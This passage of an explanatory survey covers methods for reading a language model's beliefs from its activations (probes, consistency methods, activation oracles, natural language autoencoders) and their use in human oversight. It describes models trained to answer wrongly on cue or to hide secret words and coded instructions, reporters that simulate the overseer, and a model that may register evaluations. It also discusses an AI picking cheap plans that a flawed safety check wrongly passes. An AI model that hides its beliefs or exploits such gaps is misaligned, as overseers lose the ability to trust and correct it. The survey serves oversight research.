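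They also acknowledge that their design only partly solves ELK, because the system has to express its explanations in ordinary language and its network may hold beliefs that ordinary language can't capture. If its best account of the vault used variables for which English has no words, its statement about the diamond might still be only a prediction of what people would say.

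## Reading a model's beliefs from its internal activations

The theorems of Friedl and colleagues cover training that depends only on an agent's behaviour, but the overseer of a neural network can also see inside it. As a language model reads a sentence, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word, and the overseer can copy all of them. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) compares her position with David Lewis's 1974 problem of working out a man's beliefs and desires from all the physical facts about him. A developer has nearly all the corresponding facts about a network, though nobody has them all about a person. The activations are unlabelled, so she still has to find out which of them, if any, amount to a belief that the valve is open.

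### What would make an internal state a belief

One can find out what a person believes by offering them bets, but this doesn't work for a language model because it can't collect winnings. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) therefore propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth, by which they mean a way the model marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and uses that mark to work out its output. They give four standards for such a representation, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. A state could meet any one of them without being a belief.

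| Standard | What it requires | What else could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly right where the model should know the answer | A record of what most Westerners believe |
| Coherence | A sentence and its negation get opposite readings, and paraphrases get the same one | A record of what is true in some consistent fiction |
| Uniformity | One way of reading works across different subjects | A record of what a well-informed person would say |
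| Use | Changing the state changes the output as a change of belief would | A record of the answer the model is about to give |

Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the accuracy standard is a version of the principle of charity. They apply it only to settled questions, which limits the bias towards finding agreement. But nobody can then use it directly on the questions they most want to ask, because a disputed claim such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" can't go into a test set.

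Use is the hardest standard to check because the effect a change of belief should have on the output depends on what the model is trying to achieve, so the overseer needs some idea of that goal. A model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive will both do better with more true beliefs, but they will write different things.

Chalmers adds that finding an active concept isn't enough to identify a belief. The concepts "valve" and "open" might both be active because the model believes the valve is open, believes it isn't, wants it open, or is only supposing that it is. He wants "thought logging", a running record of a system's judgements and goals, with a probability for each judgement. He thinks this work can proceed without settling whether AI systems have minds. A thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, and states as simple as these are enough to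 predict what a system will do.

### Probes trained on labelled statements

The oldest method is the supervised probe. A researcher collects statements that people have labelled true or false, runs each through the model, and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations alone. Most probes are linear, so they multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results.

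Azaria and Mitchell trained probes of this kind in 2023, and the probes were very accurate on their statements. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that none of the statements contained a negation, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original list. Researchers can easily test a probe on negations once they think of it, but it would be much harder to tell whether a probe detects "true" or "true and easy to verify online".

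A probe for "the valve is open" also detects only that proposition. Chalmers describes a more flexible design by Feng and colleagues, which has one probe for names, another for countries, and a third that detects which name the model has tied to which country. Researchers can combine the probes' outputs to get "Greg lives in Italy" without training a probe for that sentence, but they still have to supply the list of relations.

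### Looking for consistency instead of labels

Labels are a problem if people are wrong about the cases that matter. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. They turned each question into a pair of statements, one answering yes (x⁺) and one answering no (x⁻), and looked for a direction in the activations that gave the pair probabilities adding up to one. For each pair, the probe minimises

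[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term penalises inconsistency. The second prevents the probe from giving every statement a probability of 1/2, which would be consistent but useless.

The method was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average across five models and ten sets of questions. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The probe's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent, so the activations still contained some information about the right answers.

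The method doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the better one, though they describe a way to choose between them that in principle needs no labels. The formula is also badly suited to measuring degrees of belief. Probabilities of 0.6 for a statement and 0.4 for its negation are consistent but incur a penalty of 0.16, while 1 and 0 incur none. A probe trained this way will tend to give probabilities near 0 or 1 even where the model's degree of belief is moderate.

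*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) raised a more damaging objection. A probe can make both terms of the formula zero by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. The probe gives x⁺ a probability of 1 and x⁻ a probability of 0 if the question has the feature, and the reverse if it doesn't. Consistency alone therefore can't distinguish a probe that tracks what the model knows from one that tracks whether the number of letters is even.

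This shows that bad probes exist, and the researchers' experiments show that training produces them. They gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50 per cent, and many sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In another version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method removes the most prominent difference within each pair, which is that one statement ends in "yes" and the other in "no", and assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

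The Alice result is more worrying for an overseer. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have similar trouble separating a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. If that character is the overseer, the probe acts as a human simulator, reporting what the overseer believes rather than what the model knows.

### Models trained to answer wrongly on cue

To test whether a probe follows the truth or the model's answer, researchers need a model whose answers they know differ from the truth. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models by training eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular mistake when it contained "Bob". In addition problems, for example, the model learned to accept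 a sum in "Bob" prompts only if its first digit was one too high.

The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the right answer is also what the model will say, so a probe could learn to track either one. Training a reporter leaves the same ambiguity. To make the test harder, the researchers also trained some probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

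Each probe's score was the chance that it ranked a random true statement above a random false one (AUROC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A second measure was how far this score lay from a floor, the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, to a ceiling, the score of a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts.

| Probe | Trained on | Tested on | Share of the gap recovered |
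|---|---|---|---|
| Best supervised probe | Alice's questions | Bob's questions | 89% |
| Best supervised probe | Alice's easy questions | Bob's hard questions | 75% |
| Consistency method | Alice's easy questions | Bob's hard questions | 54% |
| Consistency method | All questions, without labels | Bob's hard questions | 15% |

The supervised results are encouraging, since the probes were trained without any prompts in which the model answered wrongly. The last row is disappointing for the consistency method, whose main attraction was that it could be trained on questions nobody can label. Perhaps the larger mixture contains more prominent features that the method picks up instead, as it did with "Banana" and "Shed". In one model, Mistral 7B, rewording the questions in ten or more styles also cut the method's share from 67 per cent to about zero.

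Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but those on later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give. Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer that does nearly as well as the best one on the trusted questions, which an overseer could identify without knowing any of the disputed answers. They also trained an alarm on Alice's easy questions alone, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Such an alarm needs no translation, but it detects only that the model is working in an unusual way, not what the model believes.

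These models had already learned the right answers when fairly light fine-tuning introduced their mistakes. The truth may therefore be easier to recover from them than from a system trained from the start to satisfy mistaken judges.

AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so even a perfect AUROC would not show how confident the model is. One could convert scores to probabilities by counting how often statements with a given score are true, but this measures the score's reliability, not the model's confidence. If a model is 99 per cent sure of a group of claims and a third of them are false, the converted score for the group will be 0.67, but the overseer needs the 0.99 to compare beliefs.

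### Activation oracles

While a probe answers only one question, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models in *Activation Oracles* to answer any question about another model's activations. Each of these oracles starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a row of placeholder symbols followed by a question in English, and the researchers add the studied model's recorded activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders.

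The oracle was trained on about a million examples. In some, it answered questions about hidden instructions given to the model, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text. In about 600,000, it predicted the words just before or after the ones whose activations it had received, which needs no human labels because the answer is in the text.

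The researchers tested the oracle on secrets they knew. In one test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle identified the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading activations. It scored 59 per cent, against 52, on models that followed coded instructions while hiding them. Methods that only prompt the model, for instance with a sentence to continue that begins "The secret is", still did better on one of the three secret-keeping tasks.

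To test whether an oracle does more than reconstruct the text a model has read, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies of 100 people and then showed each model only a name, as in "My name is Maria Silva". The oracle had to name her favourite food, which that sentence didn't mention. For three open models, it was right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for an oracle with no training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was right 35 per cent of the time. The open models could answer over 80 per cent of such questions when asked directly, so the oracle missed most of the answers they could give. But the open models did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes or no, so by the standard of coherence, it isn't clear that they believed the biographies.

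Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle often guesses wrongly without indicating uncertainty. Arya Jakkli and collaborators tried oracles on several safety-relevant tasks and titled their report *current activation oracles are hard to use*. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a version that has better training conversations and takes activations from several layers at once, though the post announcing it, *building better activation oracles*, calls the gains in capability marginal. *Split Personality Training* (2026) replaces the outside oracle with a persona trained inside the model, in the hope that the persona has better access to the model's states.

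Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five measures of confidence on four oracles, using the secret-word task, to find a way to tell good answers from guesses. The best approach was to list the possible words in advance and have the oracle score each one, which also made its answers more accurate. This is useful if the overseer wants to know whether a valve is open, shut or jammed. But if the AI has worked out something that isn't on her list, the oracle will spread its confidence over the wrong answers.

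### Turning activations into English and back

An oracle's training still depends on questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a system that removes most of that dependence. The system has two parts, both made from copies of the model. The first turns a list of activations h into an English passage z, and the second uses only z to produce a reconstruction ĥ of the activations. Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the two lists. The trained system's reconstructions account for 60 to 80% of the activations' variance.

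This objective doesn't require the passage to be readable or to mean what it appears to mean. The passage stays in English because the researchers first train both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and then penalise the describing part for drifting from ordinary text. The penalty helps prevent the two parts from developing a private code. The describing part has to paraphrase any concept that has no English name, or the concept is lost.

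Such a loss barely lowers the score. If the belief that a valve is open accounts for a thousandth of the variance, leaving it out would lower a score of 0.700 to 0.699. As with the rare explosion that barely affects entropy, a belief that accounts for little of the variance in the activations may be the one the overseer most needs to know about.

Researchers can also edit the descriptions and use them to change the model's activations. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and edited related words to match. They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. In about half of the attempts, the second line then ended in "mouse" or a rhyme for it. This is evidence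 that the model was using the described state, as the standard of use requires, although some of the new lines were odd.

In another case, an early version of the same model sometimes replied in Russian to people who wrote in English. The descriptions suggested that it had taken the writers for native Russian speakers. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. They could check that explanation against the data.

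Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no such check when they asked whether Claude believed it was being tested. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the work, the descriptions mentioned an evaluation on 26 per cent of problems in a coding benchmark and on less than 1 per cent of real conversations. The researchers accept that they can't observe the belief itself, so they tested whether the descriptions changed as one would expect. They found that rewriting a test to look more realistic made mentions of an evaluation less frequent. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a state recording only that the prompt looked artificial, or had the format of a benchmark, would change in the same way. This is a good objection, because a model could register that a prompt looks like a benchmark without concluding that it is being tested.

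### Checking descriptions against known facts

The descriptions contain many mistakes. When the model reads about a royal dynasty, for example, the description might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false details usually fit the general theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that with more training, the descriptions became better at predicting what the model would do but also contained more unsupported details.

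Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests around facts they could look up. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, blog posts by people of known age, extracts from books published between 1700 and 1920, and English essays by people with nine native languages. They asked the model to identify the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language, using 32 wordings. For almost every wording, the model did better when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text, so its activations held information that it didn't use when answering from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so there is less to discover about these traits in a stronger model.

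Another of their tests concerned why a model had made a mistake. The prompt contained 31 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option. The square marked the right option in the first 30 questions and a wrong one in the last. When Qwen answered the last question wrong, the researchers removed the square and asked again to see whether it had caused the error. They then had another language model judge from the description alone whether the square was the cause. Scores on this test didn't improve after the first 100 rounds of training, and changes to the method that helped elsewhere made little difference. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

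Long training even reduced some scores while the reconstruction kept improving. For example, the descriptions became less informative about when a book was written. This may be partly because a description can score well on reconstruction by repeating the text word for word, which gives an overseer no new information. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones made the descriptions more accurate, but only when the researchers did it in a short final stage. When they did it throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

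Developers may not have to repeat all this work for every version of a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a system trained on one model reconstructs the activations of lightly retrained versions almost as well. But this result measures the share of variance reconstructed, so the system could still lose a small but important belief.

### What a test of ontology mismatch would need

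Before anyone looked inside a network, people could already ask whether a sum is right, which word is secret or how old a blogger is. Answering such questions from activations shows that a researcher can read a known concept, but not that anyone has translated an unfamiliar one. Free-text descriptions are less restricted because nobody chooses the question, but they are still in English, and people or other language models judge them against facts that people can state. Chalmers allows that a system may have attitudes to propositions that our language can't express, and thinks we might need new notation to record them.

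A better test would use a world whose states the researchers know completely. Chalmers describes a step in this direction by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network on the board game Othello and then trained probes to read which disc was on which square. When they altered the activations so that the probe read a black disc as white, the network chose moves that suited a white disc. This test checks both whether the probe reads the board accurately and whether the network uses the information the probe reads. But the probes looked for squares and colours, the terms a human player would use to describe the board.

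Suppose instead that a network records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move, and has no variable for colour. If an overseer trains a probe for "black" only on positions where Black is to move, the probe will be right about every disc in those positions but wrong about every disc when White is to move. A correct translation also takes account of whose turn it is. It is hardly more complicated, but she could not have learned from her training positions that she needed it.

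This example suggests a design for a fuller test:

1. Build a simulated world in which the most useful variables for prediction cut across the ones people would use, and train a network on observations of it.
2. Change the network's activations to confirm that it really uses those variables.
3. Train a probe or an oracle on questions in human terms, using only cases that people label correctly.
4. Test it on cases where people would be fooled, or where the human concept and the network's nearest equivalent give different answers.
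5. Repeat the test with networks that have learned something false, for instance that a valve usually sticks, and with networks that have random weights.

Without the networks that have false beliefs, a method that always reports the truth would get a perfect score, even though it might be working out the answer itself rather than reading the network's beliefs. The networks with random weights would reveal a probe that does the network's computation itself, as the overly flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues did.

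The scoring should also allow for questions that the AI's beliefs don't settle. In the example with eight states, the overseer could train a probe to tell whether the state is in her cell 1–4, using states from the AI's cells 1–3 and 7–8, and the probe could be right every time. If the AI then finds that the state is in its middle cell, 4–6, which straddles her boundary, the probe should report that the question is undecided, because the AI's beliefs don't support a confident yes or no.

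Parts of this design already exist. Mallen and colleagues trained on cases that people can label and tested on cases where the model's answer was wrong, though Alice and Bob shared all their concepts. The networks trained on orbits come closer to a real mismatch in concepts, and physicists could check any translation between their variables. A researcher could train an oracle on questions about force, using the networks that track force, and then test whether the same training works on networks that track the ellipse. Researchers found concepts in AlphaZero that were new to grandmasters, but nobody had an independent list of its concepts to check the lessons against.

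A good result in a small simulated world might not carry over to a large language model. The language model learns from human writing, so it probably shares more of our variables than a network trained only on orbits or board positions. The overseer would have most reason to worry about variables the model learned in some other way, such as from instrument readings that no person has described.

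## What belief comparisons can do for human oversight

Suppose one of these methods works, and the overseer of a chemical plant can read the AI's probability for anything she asks about. She and the AI will disagree about hundreds of things, and she will have time to look into only a few. She needs to know which disagreements would change what she does, and the size of a disagreement in bits is a poor guide to that.

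### Differences that change a decision

Suppose she has to decide whether to keep the plant running tonight or shut it down. A relief valve may be stuck, and these are her losses:

| | Valve works | Valve is stuck |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep running** | £0 | £1,000,000 |
| **Shut down** | £20,000 | £20,000 |

If the valve is stuck with probability p, running the plant costs p × £1,000,000 on average. She should therefore shut down whenever p is above 0.02. Now compare two evenings:

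| | Overseer's probability that the valve is stuck | AI's probability | Divergence of the AI's belief from hers | Best action by her belief | Best action by the AI's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.54 bits | Shut down | Shut down |
| Tuesday | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 bits | Keep running | Shut down |

Tuesday's divergence determines whether the plant runs, although it would be easy to dismiss as noise. Monday's is more than a hundred times as large but doesn't affect what she should do.

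She can measure the difference in pounds instead. Let a be the action that is best by her own belief and a′ the one that is best by the AI's. If L′ is the expected loss calculated with the AI's probabilities, the cost of the difference is

L′(a) − L′(a′).

This is zero on Monday and £30,000 − £20,000 = £10,000 on Tuesday. Blackwell's ordering compares two sources of information across every possible decision, whereas this formula compares two beliefs for the one decision she faces.

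A small divergence does put some limit on the cost. By Pinsker's inequality, two beliefs that are 0.019 bits apart (Tuesday's figure before rounding) can't differ by more than about 0.08 in the probability of any event. With these losses, the guaranteed limit is about £80,000. To lower that limit to £1,000, she would need a divergence below about 0.000003 bits, and no method of reading a network's beliefs is nearly that precise.

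Knowing the decision also makes translation easier. Suppose several maps from the AI's variables to hers pass her tests, and they put the AI's probability of a stuck valve anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. That range is too wide to measure the AI's belief, but all of it is above the 0.02 threshold, so acting on the AI's belief means shutting down whichever map is right. A range from 0.01 to 0.03 is much narrower but doesn't settle the decision, because it includes values on both sides of the threshold.

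Her choice costs her £10,000 if the AI's probabilities are accurate, but switching to the AI's choice would cost her the same amount if hers are. The comparison therefore gives her a reason to find out why the AI gives a higher probability that the valve will stick, and perhaps to check how often valves have stuck when the AI put that probability at about 0.03.

### Correcting feedback for what the evaluator believed

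An overseer also influences an AI by scoring its behaviour, and her scores depend on what she believes it did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling those beliefs so that developers can infer her values even when her scores are mistaken.

In a simple version of the idea, she cares about certain features of the AI's behaviour, and rᵢ is the value she puts on feature i. For any piece of behaviour x, let fᵢ(x) be how far the feature is really present and bᵢ(x) how far she believes it is. Then

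score(x) = Σ bᵢ(x) rᵢ and worth(x) = Σ fᵢ(x) rᵢ.

The developers see the overseer's scores and want to infer what the AI's work was actually worth to her. Suppose the AI runs two shifts at the plant. Both meet the production target, but gas leaks during the second. The overseer notices a faint smell on the second shift and gives a leak a probability of 0.25. She scores the first shift 10 and the second 5. Meeting the target is therefore worth 10 to her. If r is the value she places on a leak, then 10 + 0.25r = 5, so r = −20. Because gas did leak, the second shift was worth 10 − 20 = −10. Developers who treated her score of 5 as the shift's worth would train the AI to prefer such a shift to an idle day worth 0.

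This works only if the scores contain enough information. Lang and Forré call this condition completeness. It requires that any two sets of values that give the same scores for all behaviour also give the same worths. The condition fails if the overseer never suspects a leak on any shift, because her scores would then be the same whether she thought leaks trivial or disastrous. Lang and Forré's example is a vulnerability in computer code that the evaluator does not detect. More feedback of the same kind would not help. But if the overseer scores one shift with an obvious leak, the developers can work out how much she minds leaks and apply that figure to the hidden one.

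The developers' model of her beliefs can also be wrong. If they assume she gave the leak a probability of 0.5 when she actually gave it 0.25, they will estimate the value of a leak as −10 and the value of the second shift as 0, the same as an idle day. Lang and Forré treat ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback as an extreme case of this mistake, because it in effect assumes that the evaluator believes whatever is true.

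They prove that an inexact model can still be good enough. It has to be complete, and it has to *cover* the true model, meaning that any values the evaluator might have must match some values in the developers' model that give the same scores and the same worths. The argument takes three steps:

1. The developers find any values in their model that reproduce her scores.
2. Because their model covers the true one, it also contains values that match hers and reproduce the same scores.
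3. Because their model is complete, two sets of values with the same scores have the same worths, so the values they found give the right worths.

The developers' model might distinguish valve leaks from pump leaks, while the human evaluator thinks only of leaks. The developers' model still covers hers, because they can give both kinds the same value. But adding features makes completeness harder to achieve, since the developers must now be able to work out the value of each kind from her scores. Lang and Forré leave to future work what happens when a model covers the true one only approximately, which is the case developers are likely to face.

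The method also needs fᵢ, a description of what really happened in terms of the features the evaluator cares about. In the example, the developers had to know that gas leaked on the second shift. If only the AI knows this, they first have to get that fact out of it, which brings back the translation problem. Modelling the evaluator's beliefs helps the developers learn what she wants, but they still need to know the AI's beliefs to tell whether she got it.

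### Whether reasons predict more than the size of a disagreement

Many decisions have no agreed loss table because people disagree about what counts as a loss. For these decisions, an overseer might use disagreement among AI agents to choose which cases to send to a person. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, ran a preliminary test of whether it helps to know how the agents differ in their reasoning, as well as how much they differ.

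The researchers took 600 comments from a hate speech dataset that records each human rater's judgment. Five copies of one language model decided whether to keep or remove each comment and explained why. Each copy had instructions to focus on a different concern: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. The researchers measured how similar the five explanations were and sorted the comments into four groups by whether the explanations were alike and whether the decisions agreed.

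The researchers expected people to disagree most about comments on which the agents reasoned alike but decided differently, since the agents might be weighing the same considerations according to different values. A rule based on the four groups scored an F1 of 0.548 at identifying the most divisive comments, compared with 0.503 for a rule that used only how different the explanations were. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of flagged comments that were divisive with the share of divisive comments that were flagged. The gain is small, and flagging every comment would have scored 0.50 because about a third of them counted as divisive.

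The result was stronger when they repeated the test on 1,000 comments in *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) and set the thresholds on separate data. The rule based on groups scored 0.59 and the simpler rule 0.51, and two other language models gave similar results. A rule that used only the agents' votes scored 0.50. The groups' correlation with human disagreement was 0.41, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.36 to 0.46. That interval includes the simpler measure's correlation of 0.38. Average human disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was as follows:

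| | Similar explanations | Different explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **At least four of five agents agree** | 0.59 (41 comments) | 0.34 (197 comments) |
| **Agents are split** | 0.81 (127 comments) | 0.73 (635 comments) |

Most of the variation comes from whether the agents' decisions agree. When the agents are split, similar explanations add 0.08. When the agents agree, people disagree more about the comments that the agents explained in similar ways. This is a possible problem for the routing rules in the preliminary study, which would automate decisions on those comments by default, but 41 comments are too few to be sure.

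Wawer and Chudziak say that the explanations may also be rationalisations the model produced after settling on an answer, and that human disagreement can come from missing context as well as from values. For example, one comment accused unnamed people of destroying "everything we built". The agents focused on harm and community norms favoured removing it, while those focused on free expression and the law favoured keeping it. They may have weighed values differently or guessed differently about who "these people" were.

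When all five agents had the same instructions, the rule based on groups did slightly worse than the simpler one. An overseer who compares explanations therefore needs agents that approach a case differently. The five agents used the same model and presumably shared most of its concepts, so the test provides little evidence about ontology mismatch.

### Whether narrow questions are enough

A loss table includes only what the overseer has thought of. Suppose the AI knows that shutting down the plant will overheat a storage tank through a reaction that no chemist has described. The overseer might agree exactly with the AI about the valve and would still make a bad decision. But as with Alice's strain of bacteria, she could get a warning by asking about a consequence she understands, such as how much damage she will find tomorrow if she shuts down the plant.

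Christiano's optimism about events people can't understand, such as the work of the tiny machines in his example, depends on questions of this kind. Christiano and colleagues call getting honest answers to such plain questions *narrow* elicitation, and they think there is a good chance it would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to grow wiser, people can leave the hard questions for later. Borderline cases don't worry them much either, because if it has become unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

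Christiano and colleagues have in mind questions about why things look normal. Suppose Alice asks Bob for the capital of France and he says "Paris". She assumes he remembers it. If someone has replaced that part of his brain with a tiny machine that computes the answer, an AI that told her "he learned it in school" would be plainly wrong. But if she asks him for a random number and he says 7 because a machine nudged one of his neurons, Christiano and colleagues would accept "it was random" as an answer, since Alice had no explanation in terms of neurons that this answer could contradict.

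They acknowledge that this leaves a gap. When people don't understand why a clever plan works, it looks like noise to them. In their example, someone who wants more paperclips shows you a carefully chosen ten-second advertisement, and five years later you decide to devote your life to making paperclips. Nothing on any one day would have looked wrong to you, so narrow questions about each day would not reveal the manipulation.

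Christiano and colleagues tentatively suggest comparing many possible futures. Before you saw the advertisement, you would have been just as happy to see any of a thousand others. If 999 of them would leave you indifferent to paperclips and one would make you a fanatic, you have reason to distrust the fanatic's opinion, even without knowing how the advertisement worked. This method requires an AI that can work out what would have happened in each case, and its results can be wrong. If people could think straight only in ordinary air, and most other mixtures of gases slowly drove them mad, then people would be sane in only a few of the possible futures, and the comparison would count against their opinions. Christiano and colleagues would therefore also give weight to conditions like those that people are used to. They call the approach plausible but far from worked out.

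### Whether translation breaks under optimisation

Narrow questions are useful only if the AI's beliefs can answer them. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, attributes a much darker view to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI. On this view, capable AI systems will use concepts so unlike ours, at least where it matters, that no faithful translation will be practical. Wentworth describes this as rejecting the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds roughly that capable minds of very different kinds will settle on many of the same concepts. He gives a deliberately simplified version of the argument:

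1. People will build AI agents that pursue goals and are far more capable than humans.
2. Human concepts will have no faithful translation into those agents' terms, perhaps because it would be too long to fit inside the system.
3. An agent that is supposed to protect humans will therefore protect whatever its own nearest concept picks out.
4. As it searches harder for efficient plans, it will find things that satisfy its concept and cost less to look after than people do.
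5. Reading the agent's internals will not give enough warning, because the readings will be rough correlations that fail in new situations.

He says the simplification is mostly in step 2. The more careful claim is that a faithful translation would be very long, so developers would need great precision to get it into the system.

The fourth step explains why a translation that is accurate on ordinary cases can fail to protect the overseer when an AI optimises its choice of plan. Suppose a translation of "people are safe" is right about 9,990 plans out of 10,000 and wrongly classifies the other ten as safe. A plan picked at random has a one in a thousand chance of being one of those ten. But if those ten are also the cheapest, perhaps because they spend nothing on keeping people safe, an AI that looks for the cheapest plan classified as safe will choose one of them every time.

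Wentworth thinks a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe is a reasonable estimate if natural abstraction fails. But he sees only about a 10 to 20 per cent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about natural abstraction. He expects most human concepts to have translations into a strong AI's terms that aren't very long.

Yudkowsky's reply under the post is more moderate than the view attributed to him. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because electrons are useful for predicting nature. He expects a worse match for concepts about what one can do, and the worst for *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand", a concept that an AI might lack if effort means nothing to it, although he would not rule out the AI having it. He considers both human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness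 to let people correct it) heavily reflective. He also guesses that he and Wentworth disagree less about translation than about whether today's training methods can reliably aim an AI at any goal, even when a good translation exists. Wentworth answered that he doesn't expect today's methods to do that either.

Another commenter objected that an AI has to predict people, and that knowing what people value helps predict what they will do, so reflective human concepts should appear somewhere in its model of us. This seems right, but such a concept may be the wrong one to read. A human simulator would use a variable for "what people would call safe", and that variable would stay at "safe" for as long as everyone was fooled.

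### The premises in dispute

Christiano and Yudkowsky may not disagree much about the valve or the diamond, which are ordinary objects whose positions help predict things. Their disagreement depends on further premises.

One uncertainty is whether the important narrow questions use concepts that translate well. "Is Alice alive?" probably does, while "Are people still in control?" is closer to the concepts that worry Yudkowsky. Most of the evidence is about the easier kind of concept. Vision and language models agree on broad categories much better than on fine distinctions, and networks trained on the same orbits can organise them around different quantities. Grandmasters did seem to learn something from AlphaZero's concepts. None of these studies tested whether a capable agent has a concept that corresponds to "in control". They give some support to Wentworth's optimism about predictive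 concepts but barely address Yudkowsky's main worry.

They also disagree about whether a translation that works in ordinary cases will keep working when an AI searches for exceptions. The evidence favours caution. For one pair of models, Jha and colleagues' translator worked well on Wikipedia passages but failed almost completely on medical records, though nobody was trying to make it fail. Christiano doesn't assume that a translation will keep working under such a search either. He hopes to find a training method that produces an honest reporter, though the impossibility theorems of 2026 show that feedback on answers alone can't guarantee one. He treats finding one as a problem researchers may be able to solve, whereas on the extreme view in Wentworth's simplified argument, the reporter has no faithful translation to learn.

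The third premise is that harm will show up in terms people understand, early enough for them to act. Factory workers who breathed asbestos could understand lung disease, but it usually appeared decades later. Christiano answers that an AI that deliberately causes such harm, or can prevent it, must be reasoning about the distant consequences in some form, and people can ask about those consequences. This is a good answer for harm the AI foresees, but if nobody foresees the harm, as with much of the early use of asbestos, there is no belief to elicit and comparing beliefs won't help.

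### How far a few easy cases can reach

Some researchers have argued that automatic translation with a safety guarantee is unlikely to be possible. The method they imagine would take a predictor and a limited set of easy cases that people have labelled correctly, and find a reporter that meets two conditions. The reporter never outputs "yes" when the true answer is "no", though it may wrongly output "no". It also correctly outputs "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

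These demands are stronger than they sound. The developers could add the newly answered cases to the easy set, train another predictor and run the method again. The new reporter would be just as safe and would answer at least one more case. If the developers could always find a suitable predictor, they could repeat this until they had turned a small set of easy examples into an oracle for every case, however strange.

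The researchers find this implausible because the right way to extend a concept often depends on what people want from it. Suppose a robot surgeon turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog looks healthy, but it will starve because it can't digest any food on Earth. A diamond that undergoes the same change is as good as before. Labels on ordinary dogs and diamonds contain no information about mirror images, so it is hard to see how a method could learn from them that the change matters for the dog but not for the diamond. A method would need the same missing information about what people value to determine when to stop extending a concept.

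They hoped to turn this into a proof of impossibility and did not succeed. Readers raised several objections:

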